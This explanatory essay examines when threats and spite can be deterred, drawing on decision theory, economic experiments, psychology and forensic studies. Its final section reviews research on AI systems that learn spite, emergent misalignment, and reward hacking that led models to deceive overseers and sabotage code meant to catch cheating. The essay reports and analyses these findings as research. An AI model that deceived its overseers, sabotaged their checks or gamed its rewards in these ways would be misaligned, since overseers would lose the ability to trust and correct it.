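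Even if Bob knows the origin of the wish, his policy can deter only someone who is still deciding whether to create it. By the time Alice comes to his door, she already has the grudge, and refusing her will cost him $10,000. The gang leader may have died since he chose his recruits, or may never have heard of the shopkeeper's policy. Defenders of functional decision theory still recommend refusing, for the same reason they recommend refusing the blackmailer whose letter has already arrived. Their critics object, as they do about the letter, that Bob cannot now affect a decision somebody made last year.

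The critics also point out that a threatener can reason the same way as the target. If Alice resolves to change herself regardless of Bob's policy, and Bob resolves to refuse regardless of what she becomes, he loses $10,000 and she has spent her money for nothing.

In other cases, nobody intended to create an extortionist. Imagine photographers who work all over a city. A few happen to like the streets where adulterous couples meet, and they make a good living by selling the pictures back to the couples. The rest can't cover their costs, so they find other jobs. Ten years later, most of the city's photographers work in those streets, and each can truthfully say he has always liked the area. The couples' payments have filled the trade with photographers who like those streets.

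### Whether evolved spite counts as shaped

Natural selection may have affected human tempers in a similar way. In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé and colleagues describe spite as a possible commitment device. People are more likely to do what someone asks if they believe he will bear large losses in a fight, so a spiteful temper could spread. They raise the idea because AI training might select for spite in the same way. The idea comes from indirect evolutionary game theory, a branch of economics, and they cite Güth and Kliemt (1998), Possajennikov (2000), and Heifetz and Segev (2004), who studied toughness in bargaining.

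In these models, people do whatever best satisfies their preferences, but those preferences spread or die out according to the material gains they bring. A spiteful person wants harm for its own sake, even if spite spread only because it made his ancestors richer.

Suppose that in Alice's game some threateners are vengeful and will press the button after a refusal, while others are even-tempered and will back down. If targets can tell them apart, they refuse the even-tempered, who earn nothing, and pay the vengeful, who earn $1,000 each without having to press, so vengefulness spreads. If targets can't tell them apart and vengeful people are rare, targets refuse everyone, and each vengeful person loses $500 by pressing. If vengeful people are instead so common that targets pay everyone, the even-tempered also collect $1,000, so vengefulness brings no advantage.

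This matches Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya's (2007) finding, which Macé and colleagues cite, that selection doesn't favour preferences about other people's welfare if others can't observe them. Selection can favour such preferences even if others observe them only some of the time. With the numbers above, and with targets who refuse anyone they don't recognise as vengeful, vengefulness is an advantage if targets recognise it more than a third of the time.

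Spite can also spread where nobody makes a demand. According to the papers that Macé and colleagues cite, this can happen under "strategic substitution", where the more one side does, the less the other gains by doing more. Suppose two fishermen sell at the same quay, where the price of a crate is $12 minus $1 for every crate the two of them land. If both care only about their own income and fishing costs them nothing, each lands 4 crates and earns $16. If one comes to care as much about reducing his rival's income as about increasing his own, he will land 6. A rival who knows this does best to cut back to 3, and the spiteful fisherman then earns $18 to his rival's $9. If the rival doesn't know and still lands 4, the price falls to $2 and the spiteful fisherman earns only $12, less than the $16 he would have earned without the spite. Two fishermen who are both this spiteful land 6 crates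 each and earn nothing, so selection would favour a milder form of spite.

If spite spread because people gave way to it, then by the defenders' rule it looks shaped to extort, and Bob should refuse anyone who has inherited it. But the rule was justified because whoever shaped the wish could foresee a refusal and decide not to bother. Natural selection has no foresight, and one man's refusal has practically no effect on which tempers people will inherit, so by refusing Bob would lose $10,000 without deterring anyone. Spite may also have other origins. Macé and colleagues mention that aggression might have helped people seize scarce resources directly, in which case it could have spread even if no victim had ever given way. Nobody can tell from an angry man's behaviour which explanation applies to him.

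Customs can respond to refusal faster than inherited tempers do. Schelling quotes an old history of India on the Bhats and Charans, hereditary bards who carried treasure through dangerous country in Gujarat. If robbers approached, a bard would announce that he would gash himself with a dagger and, if that failed, stab himself in the heart or behead his own child. Most robbers gave way because they feared the disgrace and the guilt. The bards did not hesitate to do what they had announced, because their caste's standing depended on it.

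An individual bard may have felt bound by honour without thinking about what the custom achieved. If robbers had robbed him anyway, someone would probably have died. But if robbers had done so for a generation, the custom would have brought the caste nothing but deaths, and parents would have had less reason to teach it. The first robbers to ignore the bards would have had the deaths on their conscience, while later robbers would have got most of the benefit.

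## How common these motives are among people

The danger spite poses to a target who refuses depends on how many people feel it and how much they would give up to harm someone. Economists have measured this with small sums of money and psychologists with questionnaires. Both find spite in a sizeable minority of people, but neither method shows how many would accept a large loss to act on it.

### Paying to destroy a stranger's money

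Zizzo and Oswald (2001), in *Are People Willing to Pay to Reduce Others’ Incomes?*, put 116 people, mostly students, into groups of four. Everyone could win money by betting, but the two people in each group whose surnames came first in the alphabet received larger stakes and a gift. After the betting, these two had about £11 each and the others about £6. Each person could then pay to "burn" the others' money anonymously. Burning a pound cost between 2p and 25p, depending on the session, and nobody could gain money by doing it.

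In the main sessions, 62.5% of people burned some of the other players' money, and the average person lost nearly half their earnings. Much of this burning had motives other than spite. Most people burned the richest player's money at least as heavily as the others', and the disadvantaged players cared whether the money was deserved. The advantaged players seem to have burned money partly because they expected others to burn theirs. Someone who objects to undeserved gifts would not have that reason to burn money in a group where everyone had earned the same.

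Zizzo's later experiment, *Fear the Evil Eye*, reduced the motive to hit back. It carried out only one randomly chosen person's decision in each group, so anyone whose decision counted was safe from everyone else's. Almost half of the participants still chose to burn, and they destroyed about 23% of the others' earnings.

Economists had already used other experiments to estimate how many people are spiteful. Zizzo and Oswald worked out what three of these estimates implied for the burning game. One implied that at most 7% of people would burn money, another at most 34.5%, and David Levine's, from 1998, at most 86%. Only Levine's limit was high enough to fit the share of people who burned. But his model also predicts that people will burn less as the price rises, and that they will treat a gift and a winning bet alike. Zizzo and Oswald found that price had no effect on whether people burned,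 and that many cared about the difference between gifts and winnings. The 86% is also only an upper limit on how many people might burn money in one unequal game, so it doesn't mean that 86% of people are spiteful.

In *The Pleasure of Being Nasty* (2008), Abbink and Sadrieh tried to remove unfairness as a motive. They paid 40 students at Tilburg University to evaluate magazine advertisements. After each round, a student could destroy up to 80 cents of an anonymous partner's earnings, at no cost and for no gain. Both partners could expect to earn the same amount. In the open version, the partner could see how much the student had destroyed. In the hidden version, a random draw also destroyed some of the partner's money, so the partner usually couldn't tell whether the student had destroyed any of it.

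The students destroyed money in 8.5% of decisions in the open version and 39.4% in the hidden one. Those who had earned less than they could expect their partner to earn didn't destroy more. In the open version, students retaliated at once when their partner destroyed their money, but in the hidden version, those who had just lost a lot didn't destroy more than others. Abbink and Sadrieh concluded that people take pleasure in being nasty, but accepted that some students might have destroyed money only because they expected their partners to.

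Jeon and Mago (2026), in *The Dark Side of Human Decision-Making*, review the many versions researchers have run of a game in which people can destroy a partner's money. In one of these, *The moral costs of nastiness* (2009), people play only once and have to pay to destroy. In such a game reported by Abbink and Herrmann in 2011, 25.8% of people destroyed money in the hidden version and 10% in the open one. More than half of the destroyers in the hidden version expected their partner to destroy money too, as did 86% of those in the open version.

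To rule out fear as well, researchers have let only one of the two players do damage. Jeon and Mago describe four such experiments, with mixed results. Abbink and de Haan (2014) found that nobody struck when the other player was powerless, although 77.8% did when either player could disable the other. Simunovic and colleagues (2013) found that 4% struck a powerless player and about half struck when both players could. When they added a way to block an attack, most of those who had been striking first protected themselves instead. Kessler and colleagues (2012) found a rate of 15.5% against powerless players. Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), who tested more than 400 Americans online and made destruction free, found about 11%.

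When fear and envy are ruled out as motives, between none and a sixth of people harm a stranger who has done nothing to them. Some of these people may only be bored or playing around. Müller and colleagues (2022) found that people destroyed less money if they had something else to do, and hardly any if the experimenters described it as belonging to the whole group. Blackwell and Diamond (2017) had some participants hug before the game. None of them destroyed any money, compared with 22% of those who hadn't hugged. People whose wish to harm is this easily removed would probably be deterred by the prospect of ten years in prison.

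*Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes a general preference for doing serious harm to others, whatever they have done, as rare in humans. It gives no figure, but the results of the one-sided games support this judgement. They also suggest that a petty form of the same motive, which people act on when doing harm takes little sacrifice, isn't especially rare. This matters in settings where harming others is easy, such as online extortion.

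### Cost, secrecy and company

The laboratory evidence that cost deters burning other people's money is surprisingly weak. In Zizzo and Oswald's main sessions, people burned about as much at 10p in the pound as at 2p, and noticeably less only at 25p, a price the researchers had expected to stop most of the burning. Zizzo found that up to a price of about 22p, a 10% rise in price reduced the amount burned by less than 10% (a price elasticity below one), so people spent more on burning as it became more expensive. But in a one-sided version that Zizzo ran in 2003, people burned less and responded more to price, as one would expect if fear had driven some of the burning.

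*Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior* (Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo, 2022) combined 93 studies covering 22,200 people. Participants destroyed other people's money in about 30% of the decisions where they could, and destroyed about a fifth of the maximum. They destroyed something 34% of the time when it was free and 29% of the time when it cost them money, though the uncertainty ranges for these two figures overlap. The experiments differed too much to test whether destruction falls further as the cost rises, which would be the most useful thing to know about a threatener.

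All of these prices are low. In Abbink and Herrmann's game, destroying a dollar cost about 20 cents, and a quarter of people paid it when they could hide what they had done. At that rate, ruining Bob would cost $2,000, though Alice's button costs only $500. It is hard to believe that a quarter of people would pay $2,000 to ruin him, because someone who gives up small change in an experiment may still care about a month's wages, and ruining a man is worse than costing him a few dollars. Masclet and Rebière (2023) found that people destroy only slightly less when the money is real than when it is imaginary, but this is little evidence of how they would behave with amounts that would change anybody's life.

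In experiments that vary secrecy directly, it seems to matter more than cost. Destruction was more than four times as common in the hidden version of Abbink and Sadrieh's game as in the open one, and more than twice as common in Abbink and Herrmann's. In rural Namibia, Vorlaufer (2019) tested 480 people and found that 29.8% destroyed money when the experimenter could identify them but the other participants couldn't. The rate was 15.8% when they had to tell the experimenter their choice in person. Oddly, it was only 19.4% when nobody could identify them.

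The combined data are less clear. Karakostas and colleagues found a rate of 14% when participants other than the victim could see the destruction, but only four of their 332 treatments were of this kind. The rate was 31% when the victim could see it, about the same as when nobody could. Comparing different games is less reliable than changing one feature of a single game, so the experiments on secrecy probably deserve more weight.

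A threatener who makes a demand in person gives up the cover that the hidden versions provide, so the open rates are a better guide to her behavior. An anonymous extortionist on the internet is closer to the hidden versions, since his victim knows someone did the harm but can't identify him.

People can also be more destructive in groups. Bauer and colleagues (2024) tested more than 10,000 people, including national samples of adults, and found that destruction rose from roughly 4% to 13% when people decided in groups. They attribute this to shared responsibility, because the effect shrank when group members had to justify their choices or others could observe them. A gang or an online network may therefore cause harm that few of its members would cause alone.

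Hostility to particular groups is easier to produce than hostility to everyone. In eastern Slovakia, Bauer and colleagues (2018) found that adolescents who had seen a peer destroy money were more than twice as likely to copy him if the victim was Roma. Those with peaceful peers hardly discriminated. Chowdhury and colleagues found that both Republicans and Democrats destroyed more once they knew the other person's politics. Simunovic and colleagues found no such effect with arbitrary groups created by the experimenter. Macé and colleagues also think a wish to harm outsiders is more common than a wish to harm people in general, and point to its role in genocides and war crimes.

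Hardship seems to encourage malice as well. Prediger and colleagues (2014) compared herders from two parts of southern Namibia that have similar cultures but different amounts of pasture. In the area with less pasture, 40% paid to destroy a stranger's money, compared with 23.3% in the other. Among herders who didn't expect the stranger to destroy their money, the figures were 22% and 7%. An estimate from students in a rich country may therefore be too low for places where kidnapping is common.

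### Revenge and anger

The strangers in these games had done nothing wrong, but in the experiment in *Credible Threats* (Dufwenberg, Li and Smith, 2025), people could punish someone who had just taken money they wanted. The experiment is also unusually close to Alice's situation because many participants threatened first.

The first of two players decides how to share $20. She can leave the larger part to the second player or grab it for herself. If she grabs it, he can accept what is left or punish her by leaving them both with nothing. Grabbing costs him $10 in every version of the game, but the amount left for him varies, and so does the amount he gives up by punishing her.

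The researchers ran 16 sessions with 294 participants, each playing 20 rounds with changing partners. Half of the sessions allowed no messages. The table shows how often the second player punished in those sessions, in the simple game and in a longer one where the first player had to grab twice.

| Cost of punishing | Loss to the person punished | Punished in the simple game | Punished in the longer game |
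|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $19 | 65% | 69% |
| $2 | $18 | 48% | 54% |
| $3 | $17 | 38% | 37% |
| $4 | $16 | 23% | 23% |
| $5 | $15 | 8% | 17% |

Most people would pay a little for revenge, but few would pay a lot. Willingness to punish fell steeply as the cost rose, much more than in the burning games. Cost can't explain the whole drop, because the more expensive punishments also did less damage. The participants also knew that only one of their 20 rounds would count for payment, so each punishment cost them less on average than its stated price.

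In the other sessions, the second player could send a message before the first player's choice or, in the longer game, after her first grab. More than half of the messages were threats to punish. Threats worked fairly well in the simple game, where the first player shared 66% of the time after a threat and 46% after any other message. If she grabbed anyway, the second player carried out his threat 43% of the time. Players who had sent some other message punished only 18% of the time. The rates in the longer game were 43% and 23%.

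Most of the people whose threats failed backed down, but a large minority gave up money to carry them out, even though they had no reputation to protect. Dufwenberg and colleagues explain this by frustration. A player who makes a threat expects it to work, so he is angrier when it doesn't. Another possibility is that people who already meant to punish were more likely to say so. The overall punishment rate was 30% whether or not players could send messages, which fits that explanation. But when players stated beforehand how likely they were to punish, the average was about 45% with messages and 38% to 39% without, so sending a threat probably made some of them more inclined to punish.

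In a review of research on revenge quoted by Macé and colleagues, the psychologists Jackson, Choi and Gelfand (2019) found that people mention deterrence when asked to justify revenge, and feel better about taking it if it has changed the offender's behaviour. But in experiments, people also punish strangers they know they will never meet again. Vengeful people often feel less safe than others, which would be strange if they took revenge for protection. The psychologists conclude that deterrence "may be among the least influential" of the immediate causes of revenge. People could still have picked up the habit of punishing in ordinary life, where they do meet offenders again. For a target who has just refused a demand, it makes little difference whether the threatener acts from habit or desire.

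People sometimes take revenge on someone who didn't cause their grievance. Grosch and Rau (2020) had people work and then denied some of them their pay under a discriminatory rule. Those who got nothing destroyed more of their co-workers' earnings than people did under fairer rules, although the co-workers hadn't made the rule. This resembles the simple anger that Battigalli and colleagues describe.

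During the COVID-19 pandemic, Takahashi and Tanaka (2021) found that people in Japan would pay to reduce donations to shops that had stayed open against the government's request. When the researchers told them that a shop was taking safety precautions or was close to bankruptcy, their willingness to punish it fell back to its ordinary level. A target who can't meet a demand may therefore do better to explain why than just to refuse, though the participants had suffered no personal loss.

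Macé and colleagues call the preference for punishing some kinds of wrongdoing ubiquitous in humans. Experiments support this for revenge after a personal slight, when revenge requires little sacrifice. Macé and colleagues note that researchers dispute whether people punish wrongs done to others as readily in ordinary life as in the laboratory. In 2021, only about 12% of respondents to the Socio-Economic Panel, a long-running German household survey, put themselves on the "true" side of a seven-point scale for the statement that they take revenge if they suffer a serious wrong. Even if nearly everyone recognises the impulse, fairly few people may act on it when it matters.

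### What people say about their own malice

Psychologists can use questionnaires to ask about harms that no experiment could allow. In 2014, Marcus and colleagues published the Spitefulness Scale, which asks about situations in which people could hurt someone but would be worse off themselves. One item asks whether they would take a punch so that someone they disliked would receive two. Moshagen and colleagues later included this item in a 16-item questionnaire on malevolent traits in general, and released the answers of more than 37,000 people in over 30 countries.

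| Statement, in paraphrase | Malicious answer | Share giving it |
|---|---|---|
| I would take a punch so that someone I dislike gets two | Agree or strongly agree | 21% |
| I would like to make some people suffer, even if I went to hell with them | Agree or strongly agree | 17% |
| Hurting people would make me very uncomfortable | Disagree or strongly disagree | 12% |

Taken literally, these answers describe many people who value harming others more than what they lose by it. But it is easy to say you would take a punch, and most of the people who agreed have probably never done so. The statement about hell refers only to "some people". A respondent could be thinking of a man who abused her as a child, in which case she is vengeful but no danger to anyone else. Some people may also have answered as a joke. Others will have hidden their malice, which is the more worrying error because the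 most malicious people have the strongest reason to hide it.

Malicious traits tend to occur together. In a 2018 study of 1,261 people, Moshagen and colleagues found that spitefulness correlated at 0.74 with psychopathy, which involves callousness and a lack of guilt, and at 0.59 with sadism. A correlation of 1 would mean that one score predicted the other exactly. Moshagen and colleagues take the pattern as evidence of a single underlying disposition to pursue one's own interests at other people's expense, which they call the "dark factor". People with this disposition may disregard the harm they do, accept it or deliberately cause it.

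Only the last of these makes someone harm-valuing. A callous kidnapper gets no more from killing a hostage than anyone else would, but he doesn't feel the horror that would stop most people. In Alice's game, callousness lowers c, her cost of carrying out the harm, and leaves v, its value to her, at zero. If only her conscience kept her from pressing the button, a callous Alice would be nearly indifferent about whether to press it, and a slight grudge would be enough to make her press it. The questionnaires mix callousness with valuing harm, and a target has reason to fear both.

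A few experiments have tested whether people who score high on sadism will go out of their way to cause harm. Buckels and colleagues (2013) offered 71 people a choice of unpleasant jobs. About 27% chose to kill insects in a grinding machine and another 27% chose to help kill them, while the rest chose to clean toilets or put a hand in ice water. Unknown to the participants, the machine left the insects unharmed. People with higher sadism scores were more likely to choose the killing, and sadists who did so reported more pleasure than those who chose another job. In the noise-blast experiment described earlier, from the same research, sadists were also willing to spend a few minutes on a tedious task for the chance to blast an innocent opponent.

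Questionnaires are less successful at predicting who will destroy money. Jeon and Mago call the results on personality "decidedly mixed". Raihani and Deutchman (2017) linked destruction to the "dark triad" of psychopathy, narcissism and Machiavellianism. But in Kessler and colleagues' one-sided game, neurotic and extraverted people destroyed less, and people open to new experiences destroyed more. Prediger and colleagues also found that 16% of the herders who destroyed money had given more than most to a common fund in another game, so someone who harms a stranger in one experiment isn't necessarily malicious in general.

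Some people say they want destruction on a much larger scale. In surveys of what they call a "need for chaos", first presented in 2018, Petersen, Osmundsen and Arceneaux found that about a quarter of the Americans they asked agreed that society should be burned to the ground. They associate this wish with people who want status and feel that the existing order denies it to them. If that is right, many of these people hope to gain something from the destruction, and their answers reflect frustration more than any plan to hurt somebody. A person who truly wanted destruction for its own sake would be hard to deter by refusing his demands, since nobody could offer him anything he wanted more.

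### Malice among people with power

A threatener with an army or a large organisation can do more harm than Alice, and may face less personal risk because subordinates carry out the threats. It would therefore matter a great deal if malicious people reached powerful positions more often than others. Some researchers who study long-term risks argue that they do, because such people want power more, have fewer scruples about how they get it, and are good at keeping it.

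Some evidence suggests that people with dark personality traits want power more and are more common among those who seek or hold it. Houston (2019) found that psychopathy, narcissism, Machiavellianism and sadism were all associated with a stronger desire for power. Sanz-García and colleagues (2021) combined 16 samples from the general population, totaling 11,497 adults, and estimated that 4.5% were psychopathic. In samples from certain occupations, including managers and executives, the figure was 12.9%. Maier and colleagues (2022) gave a short version of the dark-factor questionnaire to candidates for German state parliaments. The candidates scored at least half a point higher than German students on a five-point scale. This is a large gap, especially since politicians have more reason than students to give respectable answers.

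None of these comparisons is very reliable. The 4.5% estimate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 7.9%, and it falls to 1.2% when researchers use the Psychopathy Checklist, which gives a lot of weight to criminal behaviour. Candidates differ from students in age, sex and much else. Psychopathic people are more likely to end up in prison or homeless, so the trait can ruin a career as well as advance one. Babiak and colleagues (2010) found that corporate managers with psychopathic traits were good communicators and strategic thinkers but poor at managing people.

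The evidence is also mostly about narcissists, who want admiration, and Machiavellians, who want results, rather than people who gain from harm itself. Refusal should deter a Machiavellian better than almost anyone, since he will drop a threat that won't work. A narcissist is harder to predict because he may take a public refusal as a humiliation. There is much less evidence on whether people who enjoy others' suffering rise to power. Early research linked sadism to a desire for dominance, but this may only reflect the other traits that sadists tend to have. Historians and psychiatrists have described several dictators as sadistic. These cases show that sadists can reach the top, but not that they do so more often than chance would predict.

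Dictators may also have risen under unusual conditions. Nai and Maier (2023) suggest that narcissistic and psychopathic politicians do best in turbulent or highly competitive times. If so, the share of malicious leaders would be highest during wars and revolutions, when ultimatums are also common.

### People who threaten to kill

The experiments and surveys cover people in general, most of whom will never threaten anyone, but forensic psychiatrists have followed people who did. *Threats to kill* (Warren and colleagues, 2008) traced 613 people convicted of making such threats in the Australian state of Victoria. Within ten years, 44% had a further conviction for violence, and 19 people (3%) had killed someone. Among the 43% who had been in contact with psychiatric services, the rate of later violence was 58%, which implies about a third among the rest.

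These people were far more dangerous than the average citizen, and police have good reason to take such threats seriously. But very few did what they threatened. Even if all 19 killings had been of the person originally threatened, 97% of the threats to kill would not have led to a homicide conviction within ten years. A threat to kill seems to be a much better sign that someone is violent than that they will kill.

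The 44% is harder to interpret. It covers violence against anyone, for any reason, within a decade, and a man who hits a stranger in a bar eight years later isn't carrying out his threat. It also leaves out violence that the victim didn't report or the police couldn't prove. People whose threats were serious enough to lead to a conviction are probably more dangerous than most people who make threats in a quarrel, though the conviction may have restrained some of them.

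Many threats to kill also contain no demand. A husband who shouts at his wife that he will kill her may want to frighten her or may just be in a rage, and there may be nothing she could concede. The follow-up figures don't separate these threats from extortion, or victims who gave in from those who refused, so they can't show whether refusing made violence more likely.

Laboratory studies have the opposite weakness. Dufwenberg and colleagues recorded every threat, every answer and what the threatener did next, but the threats were about a few dollars. Their 43% and Warren and colleagues' 3% measure different things. The first is how often people carried out a low-stakes, legal threat that had just failed, and the second is how often convicted threateners went on to commit a crime that could send them to prison for life. How often an extortionist carries out a refused threat probably depends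 on where the threat falls between those extremes. The rate may be close to 43% for someone who only has to press a key to publish a photograph.

The share of malicious people in the population could also be a poor guide to their share among extortionists. Most extortion is done for money, which attracts people who aren't especially cruel, but it requires a willingness to frighten and hurt that most people lack.

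## Whether AI systems could come to value harm

AI systems get their aims from training, so human tempers are a poor guide to them. Suppose a company builds an AI system whose only goal is to produce as much steel as possible. It might threaten a mine owner to get his iron ore, but it would gain nothing from his suffering. It would be an instrumental threatener, and a refusal it foresaw would deter it under the same conditions in which it would deter Alice. The same is true of nearly any goal picked at random, because most goals don't refer to what somebody else wants, as a spiteful goal must, or to what somebody else feels, as a sadistic goal must.

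Developers train AI systems on human writing and human approval rather than picking their goals at random. To earn approval, a system has to learn much about what people want and what hurts them. That knowledge would also be useful to a system that wanted to hurt people, so the question is whether training could produce such a desire.

### How training could reward spite

Developers train an AI system by repeatedly adjusting it towards whatever scores well. *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful* describes four ways spite could help a system score well or arise as a side effect of training.

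Spite can work as a commitment device, as it may have in human evolution. Developers might train bargaining agents by letting them haggle over $100 and keeping those that earn the most. An agent that enjoys wrecking a deal after a poor offer will sometimes get nothing. But if its partners can see from its record that it wrecks such deals, they may offer it $60 where they would offer a milder agent $40. Training will then favour the agent that enjoys wrecking deals.

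AI systems could also learn spite from competition. Suppose two agents have 10 points each, and one can spend a point to destroy three of the other's. It would finish with 9 points to its rival's 7. Developers who select agents by their own point totals would count this as a loss, but developers who keep whichever agent comes first would reward it. The agent might learn to do harm only when harm helps it win, or it might learn to want its rivals to do badly. Both would work equally well in training, but an agent that wanted its rivals to do badly would go on harming others where there is nothing to win.

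A third possibility is that a system copies spite from people. If the people it imitates often retaliate when they gain nothing by it, a system that likes retaliating will match their behaviour better than one that retaliates only when it pays. Macé and colleagues add that negotiators tend to overestimate how much one side's gain is the other's loss. Negotiators' behaviour may therefore look more hostile than their motives are. Imitation is the closest of these possibilities to how developers train language models, which first learn to predict human text.

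Finally, a system may learn spite from training that never rewarded it. If every agent in a simulation cooperates until another one cheats, and then punishes the cheat forever, no agent cheats and none is punished. Training therefore never corrects a punishment that is far too harsh, and the problem appears only when one of these agents meets a cheat after its release. Macé and colleagues also suggest that a plain wish to punish may be simpler to learn than a calculation of when punishment is useful. They compare this to religious doctrines of eternal torment, which go well beyond what deterrence could require.

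These are hypotheses from 2023, and Macé and colleagues didn't test them. They do at least imply different remedies.

### Reversed signs and malicious owners

A programming error could turn a good objective into its opposite. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (Ziegler et al., 2019) describes a small case at OpenAI. Researchers were training a language model on human ratings when a code change flipped the sign of the reward, so the model learned to write what people rated worst. This would normally have produced gibberish, but the same error also flipped the term that kept the text natural. Raters had been told to give very low marks to sexually explicit writing, so the model soon wrote nothing else. The researchers were asleep during the training and noticed the problem only after it had finished.

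The model in this case made no demands of anyone, and the researchers could simply fix the code. But it stayed competent even though its objective was reversed. The same error in a system that could accurately track human welfare and act in the world would produce something close to a sadist, without the selection pressures that Macé and colleagues describe.

A malicious person can also direct an AI system to hurt someone. The value of the harm, v, is then the person's, and the system only supplies the means, so removing spite from the system wouldn't help the victim. An agent that can write and post a thousand messages overnight also makes c, the cost of carrying out the harm, very small, so even a mildly spiteful owner could gain from using it.

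### Four ways to read harmful behaviour

There may be several quite different explanations when a language model generates text saying it would like to enslave humanity, or gives up some of its own payoff in a game to punish another player. The explanation matters to a target because a policy of refusing threats works in only some of these cases.

| Reading | What would support it | Would an expected refusal deter the system? |
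|---|---|---|
| Harm as a means | The harm stops when it no longer helps the system reach another goal | Yes, if the system foresees the refusal |
| An imitated character | The behaviour resembles a type found in stories or online, and changes with the prompt or a little retraining | It depends on how the character would respond |
| A stable preference for harm | The system gives up something it otherwise pursues in order to cause harm, in many settings | Not if the preference is strong enough |
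| Noise | The choices follow wording, position or chance, not the harm itself | No, but conceding wouldn't help either |

A single harmful answer fits all four readings, so one needs to know how the behaviour changes when the circumstances do.

### Emergent misalignment

In 2025, Betley and colleagues gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, extra training on about 6,000 programming tasks answered with insecure code. Its answers afterwards included malicious advice on subjects unrelated to code and calls to enslave humans. Researchers call this emergent misalignment.

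Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and several other subjects. They asked one model, trained on bad car-maintenance advice, for ten ways to make money quickly, and it first suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money. They also found the effect in a reasoning model that they rewarded for wrong answers without showing it any examples.

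Other researchers have since repeated the experiment with models that anyone can download. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) trained four such models on subtly harmful advice. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) and *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) report further cases.

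| Source | Model | Subject of the bad training data | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetter and colleagues | Llama 3.1 8B | Medicine, law, security | 23–27% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | The same | 21–27% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 2 9B | The same | 17–28% |
| Vetter and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | The same | 25–35% |
| *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* | Three fine-tuned versions of one model | Medicine, finance, sport | 27%, 35% and 27% |
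| *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* | Llama 3.3 70B | Risky finance | 41% |

When Vetter and colleagues trained the same four models on good advice instead, the rate never rose above 0.5%. The effect is real and easy to produce, but these percentages don't show how often a model expresses a wish to hurt people. Wang and colleagues count an answer as misaligned if it shows malicious intent to harm or control humans, or if it promotes anything illegal or unethical, so the advice to rob a bank counts. Only about 7% of their test questions asked for the model's opinion of humans. The rates also depend on which questions researchers ask, since *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the misalignment was broad but uneven from question to question.

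Most of the evidence favours the explanation that the misaligned models are imitating a character. Wang and colleagues used a tool that separates a model's internal activity into about two million features, and looked for features that became more active after the bad training. One, which they call the "toxic persona", was more active in every misaligned model they examined. In ordinary text, it responds most strongly to quotations from morally dubious characters. Turning it up made the normal GPT-4o answer like a comically evil villain, and the misaligned versions became less misaligned when it was turned down. Some of the misaligned reasoning models wrote in their reasoning that they were playing a "bad boy". On this account, a model learns many characters from the text it reads, and training it to give bad advice strengthens the kind of character who would give it, including that character's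 other vices.

Vetter and colleagues found similar features in their four models. When they amplified just one of these features in a version of Gemma 3 that they had trained only on good advice, it gave misaligned answers 62% of the time. Amplifying randomly chosen features had almost no effect, which suggests the result wasn't noise. They then searched a million web pages for text that activated the harmful features, and found recurring stories of villains and domination. But such stories don't fully explain the features' origin, because training the models on those pages didn't reliably misalign them, whereas training on questions and answers that a language model had written from the same material did.

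Even taken at face value, the villains mostly want something other than suffering. Vetter and colleagues report that most of the features that cause misalignment involve the pursuit of power and control. One of these features produced the line "One world, one people, all worshipping me". A tyrant who wants worship will hurt people who refuse it but has no reason to hurt those who worship him.

The effect is also easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues almost eliminated the misalignment from the insecure-code model with about 120 examples of secure code, and correct health advice worked nearly as well, though neither kind of example mentions malice. A person's hatred of humanity would not go away so easily. But a few thousand bad examples had undone the model's good behaviour in the first place, so that behaviour doesn't look much harder to reverse than the malice.

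The results are different when models learn reward hacking, which means getting a high score without doing the task, for example by writing a program that passes the tests but doesn't work. Wang and colleagues found that training on reward hacking produced no broad misalignment (a rate of 0% on their main questions) but increased deception and sabotage of human oversight. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, reported in 2025 that reward hacking could lead to broader misalignment, including sabotage of code meant to catch cheating. Deceiving an overseer helps a model cheat, so the harm is a means to a higher score, and the model would have no reason to deceive someone who couldn't affect that score.

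### Punishment and retaliation in games

Experimenters can also test language models with the games economists use to study spite in people. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 4,068 agents built from four models with 1,159 people. One player divided 30 points between himself and another. An observer with 10 points could then give up between 0 and 9 of them to wipe out everything the divider had kept.

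The models punished more often than people did, and less proportionately. People punished more as the division became more unfair, and less as punishing became more expensive. The models rarely punished after an equal split, but their punishment rose sharply once the split was 16 to 14. They were less sensitive to cost than people were, and GPT-3.5, the oldest of the four, punished more when punishing cost more. The two reasoning models, o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1, were more sensitive to cost than the other two. Asking the models to rate their feelings first made them punish more, and in three of the four this effect was larger than in people.

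A human observer who gave up nine of his ten points to ruin someone over a 16 to 14 split would be alarming, but a language model may sacrifice nothing by doing the same, because the points are worth nothing to it. The pattern looks like an exaggerated rule about fairness, perhaps learned from how people talk about unfairness. It doesn't look like general spite, because the models mostly left fair dividers alone.

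Models seem less severe when they receive the unfair share themselves. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split some money, and the other either accepts or rejects the offer, which leaves both with nothing. *When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) reports that, as responders, all the models except DeepSeek would accept less than people would. Someone who rejects a low offer gives up money to hurt the proposer, so on this measure most of the models were less vengeful than people. However, the habit of deferring to others that developers train into assistants would also lead them to accept low offers.

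Some apparent retaliation is clearly a means to an end. In *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026), the experimenters made one company's rival suddenly increase its output, which lowered the price for both. The agent running the company raised its own output to 5 units, about 0.3 more than would have maximised its profit at that point. A round later the rival cut back, and the agent did too, although a vengeful agent would have had a reason to continue. The brief retaliation cost the agent very little.

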